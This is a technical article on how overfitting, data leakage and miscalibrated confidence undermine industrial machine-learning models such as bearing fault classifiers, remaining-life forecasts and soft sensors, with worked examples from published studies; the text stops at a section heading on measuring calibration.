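# Overfitting and prediction uncertainty as vulnerabilities in deployed industrial AI models

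## Industrial models and the two weaknesses

Manufacturers, utilities and transport operators use machine-learning models to judge the state of equipment that nobody can inspect continuously. Such a model takes in measurements, such as the vibration of a bearing or the temperatures along a reactor, and returns a fault type, a remaining life in weeks, an estimate of product quality or an alarm. Engineers choose the general form of the model but do not write the rules that turn measurements into answers. A training algorithm fits the model to past measurements with known answers.

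This kind of learning has two weaknesses that matter once a plant relies on the result. The model may overfit, learning features of the training data that do not hold for new data. It may also estimate its prediction uncertainty poorly, so that a wrong answer appears as certain as a right one.

### Four industrial uses

A fault diagnosis model takes a signal, most often vibration, and outputs a label such as "healthy" or "inner-race fault" (damage to the inner ring of a rolling bearing). Many models also attach a probability to the label. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with a 90% probability of an inner-race fault. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a missed fault costs significantly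 more than a false alarm. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so if 2% of machines have a fault, a model that labels every machine healthy is 98% accurate even though it misses every fault.

Other models forecast remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles left before a component fails or needs replacement. They take the history of sensor readings from one physical unit, called the asset, and output a number, ideally with a range around it, such as the 120 ± 15 weeks (at 95%) that Nemani and colleagues use as an illustration. If the forecast is too long, the part fails in service, and if it is too short, the operator stops a machine and discards a part that was still usable.

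A soft sensor uses easily measured quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, to estimate one that is hard to measure while a process runs, such as product composition. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, describe how a soft sensor that passes its trials becomes a measuring device in a control loop. The loop then adjusts valves based on the sensor's estimates, including any errors. According to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022), a plant without frequent quality readings easily makes off-specification product. A soft sensor that drifts unnoticed reintroduces that risk. Quality prediction on a production line works similarly. In *IEEE BigData 2021 Cup* (2021), which is set in Seagate's wafer factories, the model uses process-sensor data to predict whether a wafer will pass or fail.

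Control networks connect the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a physical process. Examples of attacks on them are scarce, so most anomaly detectors learn only what normal operation looks like. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual steps. The model predicts or reconstructs the current readings, and the difference from the actual readings forms a residual. A scoring rule then combines the residuals into one number, and the detector raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold. Much of the research uses SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, which *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. A missed attack can damage the plant, but false alarms are also a problem. A detector that scores the process once a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings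 produces 864 false alarms a day, and operators will soon stop looking at them.

Published results come mostly from recorded or simulated data. Lawrence and colleagues tallied soft-sensor publications from 2015 to 2023 and found that only 13 of 534 entries reported use in a plant, though companies may run soft sensors without publishing about them.

### Why industrial data make both weaknesses likely

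Well-run plants have few failures because operators replace parts before they break. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025), in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, note that samples of faulty or degraded conditions may be partly or entirely missing. They warn that a purely data-driven model can overfit the remaining data and produce forecasts that violate basic physics. Deliberately running machines to failure would supply the missing data, but it is slow and expensive.

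A dataset can also look larger than it is. Vieira and colleagues used 1,360 vibration signals from a widely used Paderborn University dataset, but the signals came from only 17 bearings, each recorded 20 times under each of four operating conditions. Eleven of the bearings were faulty, and seven of those were left for training after the researchers set some aside for testing. For learning how damaged bearings vibrate, the sample size is therefore much closer to seven than to 1,360. A flexible model can learn to recognise each bearing and assign it the right label, but this does not work on a new bearing. Testing will not reveal the problem if recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training and test data, which is a form of data leakage.

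Operating conditions also change because plants adjust their output to demand and raw material prices. A soft sensor built on data from one operating mode loses accuracy in another. Fewer than a third of the soft sensors that Lawrence and colleagues surveyed update themselves as new samples come in.

Finally, labels arrive late. Laboratories commonly measure a quality variable once per eight-hour shift or once a day. If the process sensors take a reading every minute, one sample per shift gives one labelled example for every 480 readings. A forecast of remaining useful life (RUL) can be checked against the true value only when the part fails, which may be years later, and never if the operator replaces the part early. A plant therefore has little labelled data for training a model or, after installation, for checking its predictions and stated confidence.

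### Risk and the generalisation gap

The standard account of supervised learning makes the first weakness precise. Let $P$ be the unknown distribution from which pairs of inputs $x$ and true answers $y$ come, let $f$ be the model, and let $L$ be a loss function that puts a number on each error. The true risk is the average loss over everything that $P$ could produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

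Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $P$. Training minimises a substitute, the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the $N$ examples at hand:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data, $R(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f)$. Because training directly reduces the error on the training data, that error is nearly always lower than the error on new data.

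Engineers estimate the gap between training error and true risk by dividing their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's internal parameters and the validation data to choose among versions of the model, such as a small network and a large one. They keep the test data out of both steps and use them for one final estimate of the true risk. If a gearbox classifier errs on 1% of its training cases and 14% of its test cases, the estimated gap is 13 percentage points. A small gap does not prove that a model is good, since a model that errs on 30% of both sets has no gap but is too inaccurate to be useful.

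Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*, explains the trade-off using a standard decomposition of error on unseen data into bias, variance and an irreducible part. Bias is the error from a model too simple for the relation it should capture. Variance is the error from sensitivity to the particular training sample, and it grows with overfitting. A more complex model has less bias and more variance. More training data reduce the variance, but a plant with seven faulty bearings often cannot collect enough.

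### Overfitting and distribution shift

A model can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with how it learned. If the data in use come from a different distribution $Q$, a perfectly sound model may perform badly. Simple algebra separates the two causes:

$$R_Q(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f) = [R_P(f) - R_{\text{emp}}(f)] + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$$

The first bracket is the generalisation gap, which overfitting makes large. The second is the effect of distribution shift. An overfitted gearbox model fails on the next gearbox of the same type under the same load, while a model that has not overfitted fails only when conditions change, such as when the plant doubles the load. A simpler model or data from more assets of the same kind will shrink the first bracket, but only data from the new conditions, or a way to detect them, will help with the second.

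Whether a failure counts as overfitting depends on the model's intended use. If the model is meant for every bearing of a given type, an unfamiliar bearing of that type is new data of the same kind, so failure on it counts as overfitting. Kläs calls this range of intended use the application scope and stresses that test results support a guarantee only within it. He adds that a test set can contain only past data, so most models will eventually fail if the relation between input and output changes over time.

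Overfitting can be hard to distinguish from a change in the plant. Shi and colleagues set an alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of residual size in normal training data, which should flag about 1% of normal operation. On SWaT, it flagged between 78.3% and 80.3% of normal test timestamps for four of five detectors, and 1.3% for the fifth. Their measurement does not identify a physical cause. The testbed may have changed between the two recordings, or the four detectors may have fitted the training period so closely that their residuals there were unrealistically small. All five detectors were tested on the same recording, so the fifth's result suggests that a change in the plant is not the whole explanation. Testing the detectors on normal data held back from the training period would help separate the two explanations, because a high alarm rate on that data would point to overfitting.

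There is also reason not to quote a simulator's detection rate for a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility, allowing each a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. On the plant data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors did worst. The two processes share no equipment, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall comes from leaving the simulator.

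### Uncertainty, calibration and coverage in one gearbox

A model might forecast that a gearbox has 40 weeks of life left. Part of the uncertainty in this forecast is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the process or the measurement, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Two gearboxes with identical readings will wear out at different times because their steel differs slightly and their future loads differ. Another part is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the limits of what the model has learned, and more relevant data can reduce it. If the training data contain only eight gearboxes that ran to failure, many different models will fit those data about equally well but give different forecasts for this gearbox.

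When variance measures the uncertainty, the two parts add up. Nemani and colleagues give the decomposition, in which $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $D$ for its training data:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta])$$

The first term is the average noise that remains if the parameters are fixed, and the second is the disagreement among plausible parameters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 weeks and the disagreement has one of 8 weeks, the total variance is 36 + 64 = 100, which gives a standard deviation of 10 weeks. A 90% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. With a bell-shaped distribution, it runs from about 24 to 56 weeks in this example. Records from many more gearboxes could narrow it towards 30 to 50 weeks, but no further.

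In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show that adding an input can resolve uncertainty that looked irreducible with the existing sensors. For the gearbox, that input might be a count of metal particles in the oil. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a sharper objection in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They find that researchers use each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, and that popular formulas can estimate the reducible part very badly. The split remains useful for deciding whether to collect more data, but a software package's figure for "epistemic uncertainty" needs testing like any other estimate.

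A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability of a cracked tooth to each of 100 gearboxes. If mechanics open them all and find cracks in about 90, the model is calibrated at that level; if they find cracks in only 60, it is overconfident. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 5% of gearboxes have cracks, a model that outputs 5% for every gearbox is calibrated but does not help mechanics decide which ones to open.

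The corresponding check for intervals is coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. A 90% interval should achieve about 90% coverage, and among methods that do so, the one with narrower intervals is more useful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, an average over all cases, from conditional coverage, which must hold for (almost) every particular input. For example, if intervals contain the true life for 78 of 80 lightly loaded gearboxes and 12 of 20 heavily loaded ones, marginal coverage is 90%, but coverage for the heavily loaded gearboxes is only 60%.

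### How the weaknesses combine

An overfitted model would do less harm if it reported high uncertainty on unfamiliar cases. Often it cannot, because its confidence is calculated from the same data that it memorised. Kläs warns that uncertainty estimates based on development data may themselves overfit, and so be overconfident on new data. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions and calculates its probabilities from the training cases in each final group. If the tree grows until every group contains only one kind of case, it will assign 100% to every diagnosis, including the wrong ones. A similar problem occurs if engineers set the width of an RUL model's interval from its training errors. Once the model has memorised the training histories, those errors are close to zero and the interval shrinks to almost nothing.

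Kläs identifies another cause that can occur even without memorisation. A model may learn to ignore signs that an input is unreliable, because they do not necessarily help it predict the answer. For example, a loose sensor mounting is a strong reason to doubt a diagnosis, even though it is little help in predicting whether a tooth has cracked.

The damage then depends on how the plant uses the model's confidence. Many plants would send diagnoses below, say, 80% confidence to an engineer and act on the rest automatically. The engineer would review an error made at 60% confidence but not one made at 99%. Because labels arrive months later, other checks may not catch these confident errors in time.

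### In what sense these are vulnerabilities

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that somebody can exploit. Attackers can exploit overfitting and unreliable uncertainty estimates, but both can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, a model may classify a machine with a rare fault as healthy with 99% confidence, leading the maintenance team to cancel an inspection. "Vulnerability" here covers both cases because the same statistical property causes them.

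An adversary can exploit a model without breaking its software, by finding or creating an input for which the model is confident but wrong. *Vulnerabilities of Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Würsch, 2025) groups attacks by stage: attackers can corrupt the training data, alter the inputs of a model in use, or study its outputs. The last group includes membership inference, which uses an overfitted model's higher confidence on its training records to determine whether a given record was among them. Each attack requires some access to the data, sensors or outputs, and how much an outsider can get varies greatly between plants. An outsider has very little access to a model on an isolated network that sends one maintenance date a month to one engineer, but that model is just as exposed to accidental failure.

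## How overfitting stays hidden until a model is deployed

A held-out test exposes overfitting only if the test cases are as unfamiliar to the model as the cases it will process in use. Data leakage, meaning information shared between training and test data, breaks this condition, so the measured generalisation gap can be small while the true one is large. Leakage also affects research outside industry, and Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier count of at least 294 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. Bearing diagnosis offers unusually clear industrial evidence because public datasets record which physical bearing produced each signal, and anyone can split the data differently.

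### What each split lets a model recognise

Vibration recordings are long, so engineers cut them into short segments, such as ten one-second segments from a ten-second recording, and treat each segment as one example. If a program randomly assigns segments to training and test data, most recordings end up in both. The model can then identify the recording, perhaps from its exact motor speed or background noise, and return the label it learned for that recording. Overlapping segments make this worse because parts of the test data are then copies of training data. With 50% overlap, each segment shares half its measurements with the next.

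Researchers often run a bearing several times under the same settings. Splitting by repetition puts some of these runs in the training data and others in the test data, keeping each recording whole. The model can no longer recognise a recording, but it can recognise the same bearing at the same speed and load, which is enough to reproduce the label it learned in training.

A split by operating condition can still hide overfitting because the same bearings appear in both the training and test data, even though the test data come from a load or speed missing from training, as might happen when a plant changes its output. A model can infer the label from any trait of a bearing that persists across loads, such as a slight irregularity in its rings. Only a split by physical bearing, with all recordings of each bearing in either the training or the test set, removes this cue.

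The split by condition is hard to defend even for a model that will monitor the same bearings for its whole life, because the health of those bearings will change. A model that classifies bearing 12 as healthy because it recognises that bearing will go on doing so after the ring cracks. Vieira and colleagues do not count it as leakage when a bearing appears healthy in the training data and damaged in the test data, because recognising the bearing would then suggest the wrong answer and make the test harder.

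### Leakage through preparation and reuse

A correct split can still leak test information into training if engineers prepare the data in the wrong order. They usually rescale signals by a mean and a standard deviation, and if they compute these over the whole dataset, the test measurements influence the training inputs. Selecting features before the split is more serious. Among hundreds of candidate features, a few will match the labels by chance, and testing cannot expose these chance matches because the test cases helped to select them. Augmentation creates extra training examples by altering real ones, so if it comes before the split, an altered copy of a test signal can end up in the training data. In a process log, a random split also lets the model train on readings from just after the moment it has to predict.

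Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, describe a procedure that avoids most of this. They divide complete recordings between training and test data before cutting them into segments. They then fit the preprocessing, tune the models and apply any augmentation using only the training data.

Repeatedly using the same test set to compare models also leaks information about it, but more slowly than training on the test cases does. Suppose 20 candidate models each have a true accuracy of 80%, and an engineer tests all of them on the same 100 cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. An engineer who reports that score overstates the model's accuracy by about 7 points, even though no test case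 entered the training data.

A flaw in data collection can go undetected despite all these precautions. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every fault recording contains interference that the healthy recordings lack. A model could pass a test on new bearings by detecting the interference.

### A toy example with a known ceiling

The best achievable accuracy cannot be determined from real data, so Vieira and colleagues built an artificial dataset for which they could calculate it. It has 48 bearings, half healthy and half faulty, with 40 samples from each. Every sample has 51 features. Three of them depend on the bearing's condition, averaging 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one. Each of the other 48 identifies one bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for the rest. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

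On a new bearing, only the three fault features help. The best rule averages them and diagnoses a fault when the result exceeds 0.75, halfway between the two classes. Averaging three features reduces the noise to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$, so the highest possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75}{0.577}\right) = \Phi(1.299) \approx 90.3\%$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Apart from sampling luck, a test score above 90.3% therefore means that the test has leaked.

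The researchers compared logistic regression with a decision tree limited to three questions in succession. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression exceeded the ceiling and looked like the better choice. On new bearings, the tree was more accurate whenever the training data contained four or more bearings.

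A calculation with made-up weights shows how a model that uses both fault features and bearing identity can score well on its training bearings and poorly on new ones. Suppose logistic regression trains on four bearings and gives each fault feature a weight of $w$. It gives the four bearings' identity features weights of $1.5w$, positive for the faulty bearings and negative for the healthy ones. On a training bearing, the identity feature moves the total by $8 \times 1.5w = 12w$ in the right direction, and accuracy exceeds 99.9%. On a new bearing, the four identity features contain only noise. The fault features still place each class $2.25w$ from the threshold, but the standard deviation of the total is now $\sqrt{3 + 4 \times 1.5^2}\,w \approx 3.46w$, compared with $1.73w$ from the fault features alone. Accuracy falls to $\Phi(2.25/3.46) \approx 74\%$.

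The three-level tree has at most seven splits, each on a single feature, so it cannot memorise many bearings individually. As the number of training bearings grows, splitting on the fault features works better. Logistic regression has a higher capacity, so it can fit more varied patterns, and a leaked test raises its score for patterns that fail on a new bearing.

### Changing only the test data

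On real data, a clean split usually differs from a leaky one in two ways. It removes familiar bearings from the test, and it leaves fewer bearings for training, which alone could lower the score. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes two earlier comparisons of leaky and cleaner splits on recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), a standard benchmark. Hendriks and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 95% to 53% when they divided the data by fault size instead of motor load. Abburi and colleagues saw a simple probabilistic classifier's score fall from 85.8% to 69.5%. Neither division was fully clean, because CWRU contains only one pair of healthy bearings and both studies used that pair for training and testing.

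Vieira and colleagues removed the ambiguity by training a neural network and then changing only the test data. They measured the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For inner-race faults, the AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen signal with that fault than to a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Neither value depends on how common the fault is or where the plant sets its alarm threshold. The macro AUROC is the unweighted average over fault types. The table shows Vieira and colleagues' results with raw vibration signals as input, including those for a third dataset, from the University of Ottawa.

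| Test data | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 63.17% | 54.25% | 87.25% |
| Training bearings under a new operating condition | 100% | 86.88% | not tested |
| Training bearings with more severe damage | not tested | not tested | 90.23% |
| New repetitions with the same bearings and conditions | not tested | 98.57% | not tested |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 100% | 98.56% | 99.88% |

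On the Paderborn dataset, the same trained network was nearly perfect on new repetitions with bearings it had seen in training, but barely better than guessing on new bearings. In separate experiments with tuned settings, the network fitted its Paderborn training data almost perfectly but averaged between 55% and 80% accuracy on new bearings, depending on how the signal was represented. The close fit to the training data rules out a network too simple for the task, and the lower accuracy on new bearings points to overfitting.

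The CWRU networks each learned from three signals, one per fault type, and scored 100% on the same bearings under other loads. To see why, the researchers examined the internal features that most influenced one network's diagnoses. These features had similar values for all signals from the same bearing but inconsistent values for other bearings with the same inner- or outer-race fault, so the network had learned traits of particular bearings. Part of the CWRU networks' drop in accuracy on unfamiliar bearings may reflect the change in fault size, because each network trained on a single size and every unfamiliar bearing had a different one.

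On the Ottawa data, testing on bearings the network had seen in training raised the score by only three points, probably largely because of the test's design. Only the severe-fault test signals came from those bearings, and the network had already trained on the same bearings in both healthy and slightly damaged states, so recognising a bearing was not enough to determine its label.

Leakage can also lead engineers to choose the wrong method. On new Paderborn bearings, an input called the envelope spectrum scored 77%, against 54% for the raw signal. On new repetitions with bearings from the training data, the two scored 100% and 99%. An engineer relying on the second test would see almost no reason to prefer the envelope spectrum, even though it scores 23 points higher on new bearings.

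The original Paderborn study, however, reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict split by bearing, and two later studies also reported strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them. Their own low scores show how badly one network generalised and don't establish the highest accuracy possible with the Paderborn data.

### How common flawed splits are

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%, and several reported 100%. Ten of the papers were randomly selected from one journal and eight came from elsewhere, so the sample is too small and informal to give a rate for the whole field. The findings agree with an earlier review of studies from 2008 to 2020, which found designs open to this bias in 40 of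 41 papers that used the CWRU dataset.

In *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues (2024) reviewed 55 papers that used the Paderborn data. They found that data leakage had likely affected ten of them and that only six had properly addressed it. In their own experiments, accuracy dropped by over 40% depending on how the data was split. These experiments used long-established statistical methods such as principal component analysis, so the problem is not confined to large neural networks.

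### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

Even a test free of data leakage may fail to separate a reliable model from an unreliable one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. These models may rely on different features and so behave differently when conditions change. An arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights, then determines which model the plant receives. Unlike a score inflated by leakage, each model's test score can be an unbiased estimate of its performance on similar data. Distribution shift alone does not explain the problem either, since one would then expect identically trained models to fail in the same way.

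Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. Under the standard equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. A forecast of remaining useful life could have the same weakness. If several laws of wear fit the first months equally well, the early data cannot determine when wear will accelerate.

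The effect also appears in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary test images, all scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the images were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images gave little indication of its score on corrupted ones. In a theoretical model, the researchers could also construct a small shift in the inputs that tripled one network's error but barely affected another with the same test error.

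Copies of a model can also differ in their confidence. D'Amour and colleagues compared the calibration of two out of ten copies of a model that detects eye disease. The two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A plant that checks calibration only on its existing sensors could miss a similar difference.

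Simple models can have this problem too. The researchers built 1,000 linear models from genetic features, many of which were so strongly correlated that one could replace another. The models performed similarly on British patients, but their performance varied widely on other patients, and their rankings in the two groups were only weakly related. Industrial measurements are often correlated in the same way. If the readings from five temperature sensors on a reactor rise and fall together, a soft sensor can rely on any of them, and the choice may not matter until one of the five drifts.

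None of these experiments used industrial data, but Knap and colleagues had a related problem in their work on bearings, where several neural network results depended on the random starting point. They retrained the most promising configurations from three starting points and gave those results precedence over the single runs. Three runs can reveal instability but give a poor estimate of its size.

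A more direct check is to train several copies of the model and compare them on stress tests, which cover behaviour that the ordinary test does not. A gearbox model, for example, might be tested on one load at a time, on data from a newly mounted sensor or on a signal with added noise. If the copies agree on the ordinary test but not on the stress tests, the training data have not determined that behaviour, and it varies by chance from copy to copy.

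### Splitting by asset

Splitting training and test data by asset prevents memorisation of individual assets from inflating the test score, though it does not improve the model itself. The split should match the intended use. If maintenance crews will replace bearings in known machines, the test should contain unseen bearings. If the company will install the model on other machines, the test should contain unseen machines. For the same reason, engineers should divide data for calibrating prediction intervals by engine. The reasoning also applies to intrusion detectors, which can memorise the attacks they trained on.

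Plants often label recordings by sensor and do not log which bearing was installed at the time. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors in that case. Holding out groups of nearby sensors or entire machines is safer, because a sensor may also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings.

Some datasets barely allow a clean split between training and test data. The CWRU dataset, for example, has only one pair of healthy bearings. Rosa and colleagues worked around this by having the model classify each type of fault separately as present or absent. A signal with an outer-race fault then serves as a negative example for inner-race faults, so the model can train without healthy signals, and all of them can be used for testing.

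The label "leakage-safe" also needs checking. Knap and colleagues never divide a recording between the training and test sets, but their test of changing loads on CWRU uses the same bearings in both, which is leakage by Vieira and colleagues' standard. In another test, Knap and colleagues hold out four Paderborn bearings, one for each class. This keeps the training and test bearings separate, but the result depends heavily on which four bearings they chose. Over 20 different splits of Paderborn by bearing, Vieira and colleagues' scores had a standard deviation of almost 18 points, so a score from one split is weak evidence of a model's performance.

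### More assets rather than more samples

Vieira and colleagues also varied the number of bearings used for training. On the Ottawa dataset, they used one to four bearings per fault type and adjusted the length of training so that every network processed about 21,600 examples, counting repeats. Scores rose with the number of bearings, and similar experiments on the other datasets showed the same pattern. Extra Ottawa bearings also brought extra recordings, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the number of bearings. Still, repeating the same recordings more often did not make up for having fewer bearings.

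The Paderborn training set had 880 signals and the Ottawa set only 36, yet the best average score on new bearings was about 80% for Paderborn and 93% for Ottawa. The training sets contained similar numbers of bearings (11 and 12), so the number of bearings does not explain the gap. One possible explanation is that each Ottawa bearing was recorded in a healthy state and at two stages of damage, so recognizing the bearing does little to help a model predict the label. All Ottawa recordings also share one speed and load, which may simplify the task. If the first explanation is right, a plant would gain more from recording each asset before and after damage than from recording the same state many times.

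Failed assets are scarce, however, and every one used for training is one fewer for testing.

### Simpler models and physical features

Engineers can reduce memorisation by giving a model features that reflect how damage works. A damaged spot on a bearing's outer ring causes a small impact each time a ball rolls over it. For a shaft turning $f_r$ times per second, the standard formula gives the number of impacts per second as

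$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\phi\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of balls, $d$ their diameter, $D$ the diameter of the circle through their centres and $\phi$ the contact angle. With nine balls, $d/D = 0.2$, a contact angle of zero and 30 turns per second, the result is 108 impacts per second. Each impact makes the metal ring at a much higher frequency. The envelope spectrum shows how often this ringing swells and fades, so outer-ring damage should produce a peak near 108 Hz on any bearing with this geometry.

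Vieira and colleagues gave such features to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and compared it with the neural network on new bearings. The forest scored higher on CWRU (85.1%, against 74.5% for the best version of the network) and on a dataset from Hanoi University of Science and Technology (80.5% against 76.9%). The network scored higher on Ottawa (93.1% against 85.6%) and Paderborn (79.6% against 69.8%). On Paderborn, the network's best input was the envelope spectrum, so physical knowledge helped there too.

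These results justify testing a simple model before choosing a complex one, but they do not show that simple models generalise better as a rule. Calculating the physical features also requires the shaft speed and bearing geometry, which a plant may not have on record for every machine.

### Regularisation, early stopping and augmentation

Regularisation discourages complex solutions during training. A common form adds a penalty on the squared weights to the empirical risk:

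$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $\theta_j$ are the model's weights, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them smaller. Decision trees have other controls, such as a limit on depth or a minimum number of cases in each final group.

A penalty on weights does not necessarily remove a shortcut, as the toy example shows. Suppose there is no noise and training must place every bearing's score a distance $m$ from the threshold. The identity features can do this with a weight of $m/8$ for each bearing, so the sum of squared weights for $B$ training bearings is $Bm^2/64$. The three fault features would each need a weight of $m/2.25$, for a sum of about $0.59m^2$, however many bearings there are. Memorising the bearings therefore incurs the smaller penalty when there are fewer than 38 of them, and learning the fault incurs the smaller penalty when there are 38 or more. Regularisation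 works best when there are enough assets that memorising them incurs the larger penalty.

Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation data stops falling, before the model has fitted every detail of the training data. It works only if the validation data come from assets that are not in the training data. If both sets include the same bearings, the validation error may keep falling while the model memorises those bearings, and training will continue for too long.

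Augmentation makes some accidental features less useful to a model. Vieira and colleagues cut segments from random positions in each training signal, which makes a fixed segment harder to memorise, and multiplied each segment by a random factor, which makes loudness a poor clue to the label. With both steps in place, performance on their validation data levelled off without later declining, so they did not use early stopping. But augmentation varies only what an engineer thought to alter, and a cropped or louder signal still comes from the same bearing and may retain the rest of its signature.

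### Choosing a model without using up the test

Each of these methods has settings, and choosing them on the test data would bring back the leakage that a careful split removed. Nested model selection avoids this by choosing settings and running the final test on separate data. With 20 bearings in five groups of four, an engineer sets one group aside and compares settings using only the other 16 bearings, again keeping each bearing on one side of every split. The engineer then retrains the model with the best settings on all 16 and tests it once on the remaining four. Repeating this for each group gives five scores, and no bearing influences the settings of a model that is later tested on it. The drawback is computing time, since comparing ten candidate settings on four inner splits for each of the five groups takes 200 training runs, plus five final ones.

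For the Ottawa data, Vieira and colleagues used a version of nesting that needs less computation, choosing settings on five splits and evaluating the best ones on 100 others. They acknowledge that bearings used in tuning can reappear in the final tests, which may make the scores slightly too high. With frequency data, the chosen network averaged 93.24% in tuning and 93.12% in the final evaluation, compared with 91.47% and 90.69% with raw signals. The small differences between tuning and final scores suggest that tuning inflated the results only slightly, although the overlap in bearings could hide some of the inflation. Full nesting would remove that doubt, but it would still select settings that suit the conditions in the existing data, and those settings can fail when conditions change.

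## Overconfident probabilities and how to recalibrate them

A clean test estimates how often a classifier errs, but not which of its diagnoses are likely to be wrong. To judge that, a plant relies on the probability the classifier attaches to each diagnosis. A neural network computes this number with a formula whose output always looks like a probability, even when it doesn't match how often the network is right.

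### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides by their sum, which makes the values add up to one. Suppose a gearbox classifier gives a score of 4 to "cracked tooth", 1 to "worn bearing" and 0 to "healthy". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of a cracked tooth is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. Only the differences between scores matter, and increasing them all in proportion raises the top probability. The formula gives 0.94 without using any record of how often such diagnoses turn out to be correct.

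### Why training can keep raising confidence

Most classification networks train on cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training cases, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the true class. The loss is zero only if every true class gets a probability of 1, which softmax can approach but never reach. A network that already classifies every training case correctly can therefore still reduce the loss by scaling up its scores. Doubling the scores (4, 1, 0) to (8, 2, 0) leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability from 0.94 to 0.997. If the prediction is correct, the loss falls from 0.066 to 0.003.

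The same doubling can increase the loss on new data. Suppose that 90% of new gearboxes with these scores have a cracked tooth and 10% have a worn bearing. Doubling the scores raises the average loss from 0.37 to 0.60, because the loss on each error rises from 3.1 to 6.0. Accuracy stays at 90%, so an engineer who watches only accuracy will not notice the increase in loss.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) documents this effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have preserved better probabilities but left the test error about two percentage points higher. The paper also reports worse calibration in larger networks and in networks with a weaker penalty on squared weights, but does not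 claim to show the cause.

A model can be overconfident without memorising its training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work by Bai and colleagues showing that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with a large dataset and few parameters. A plant that uses a simple model therefore still has to check the model's probabilities.

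### Measuring calibration

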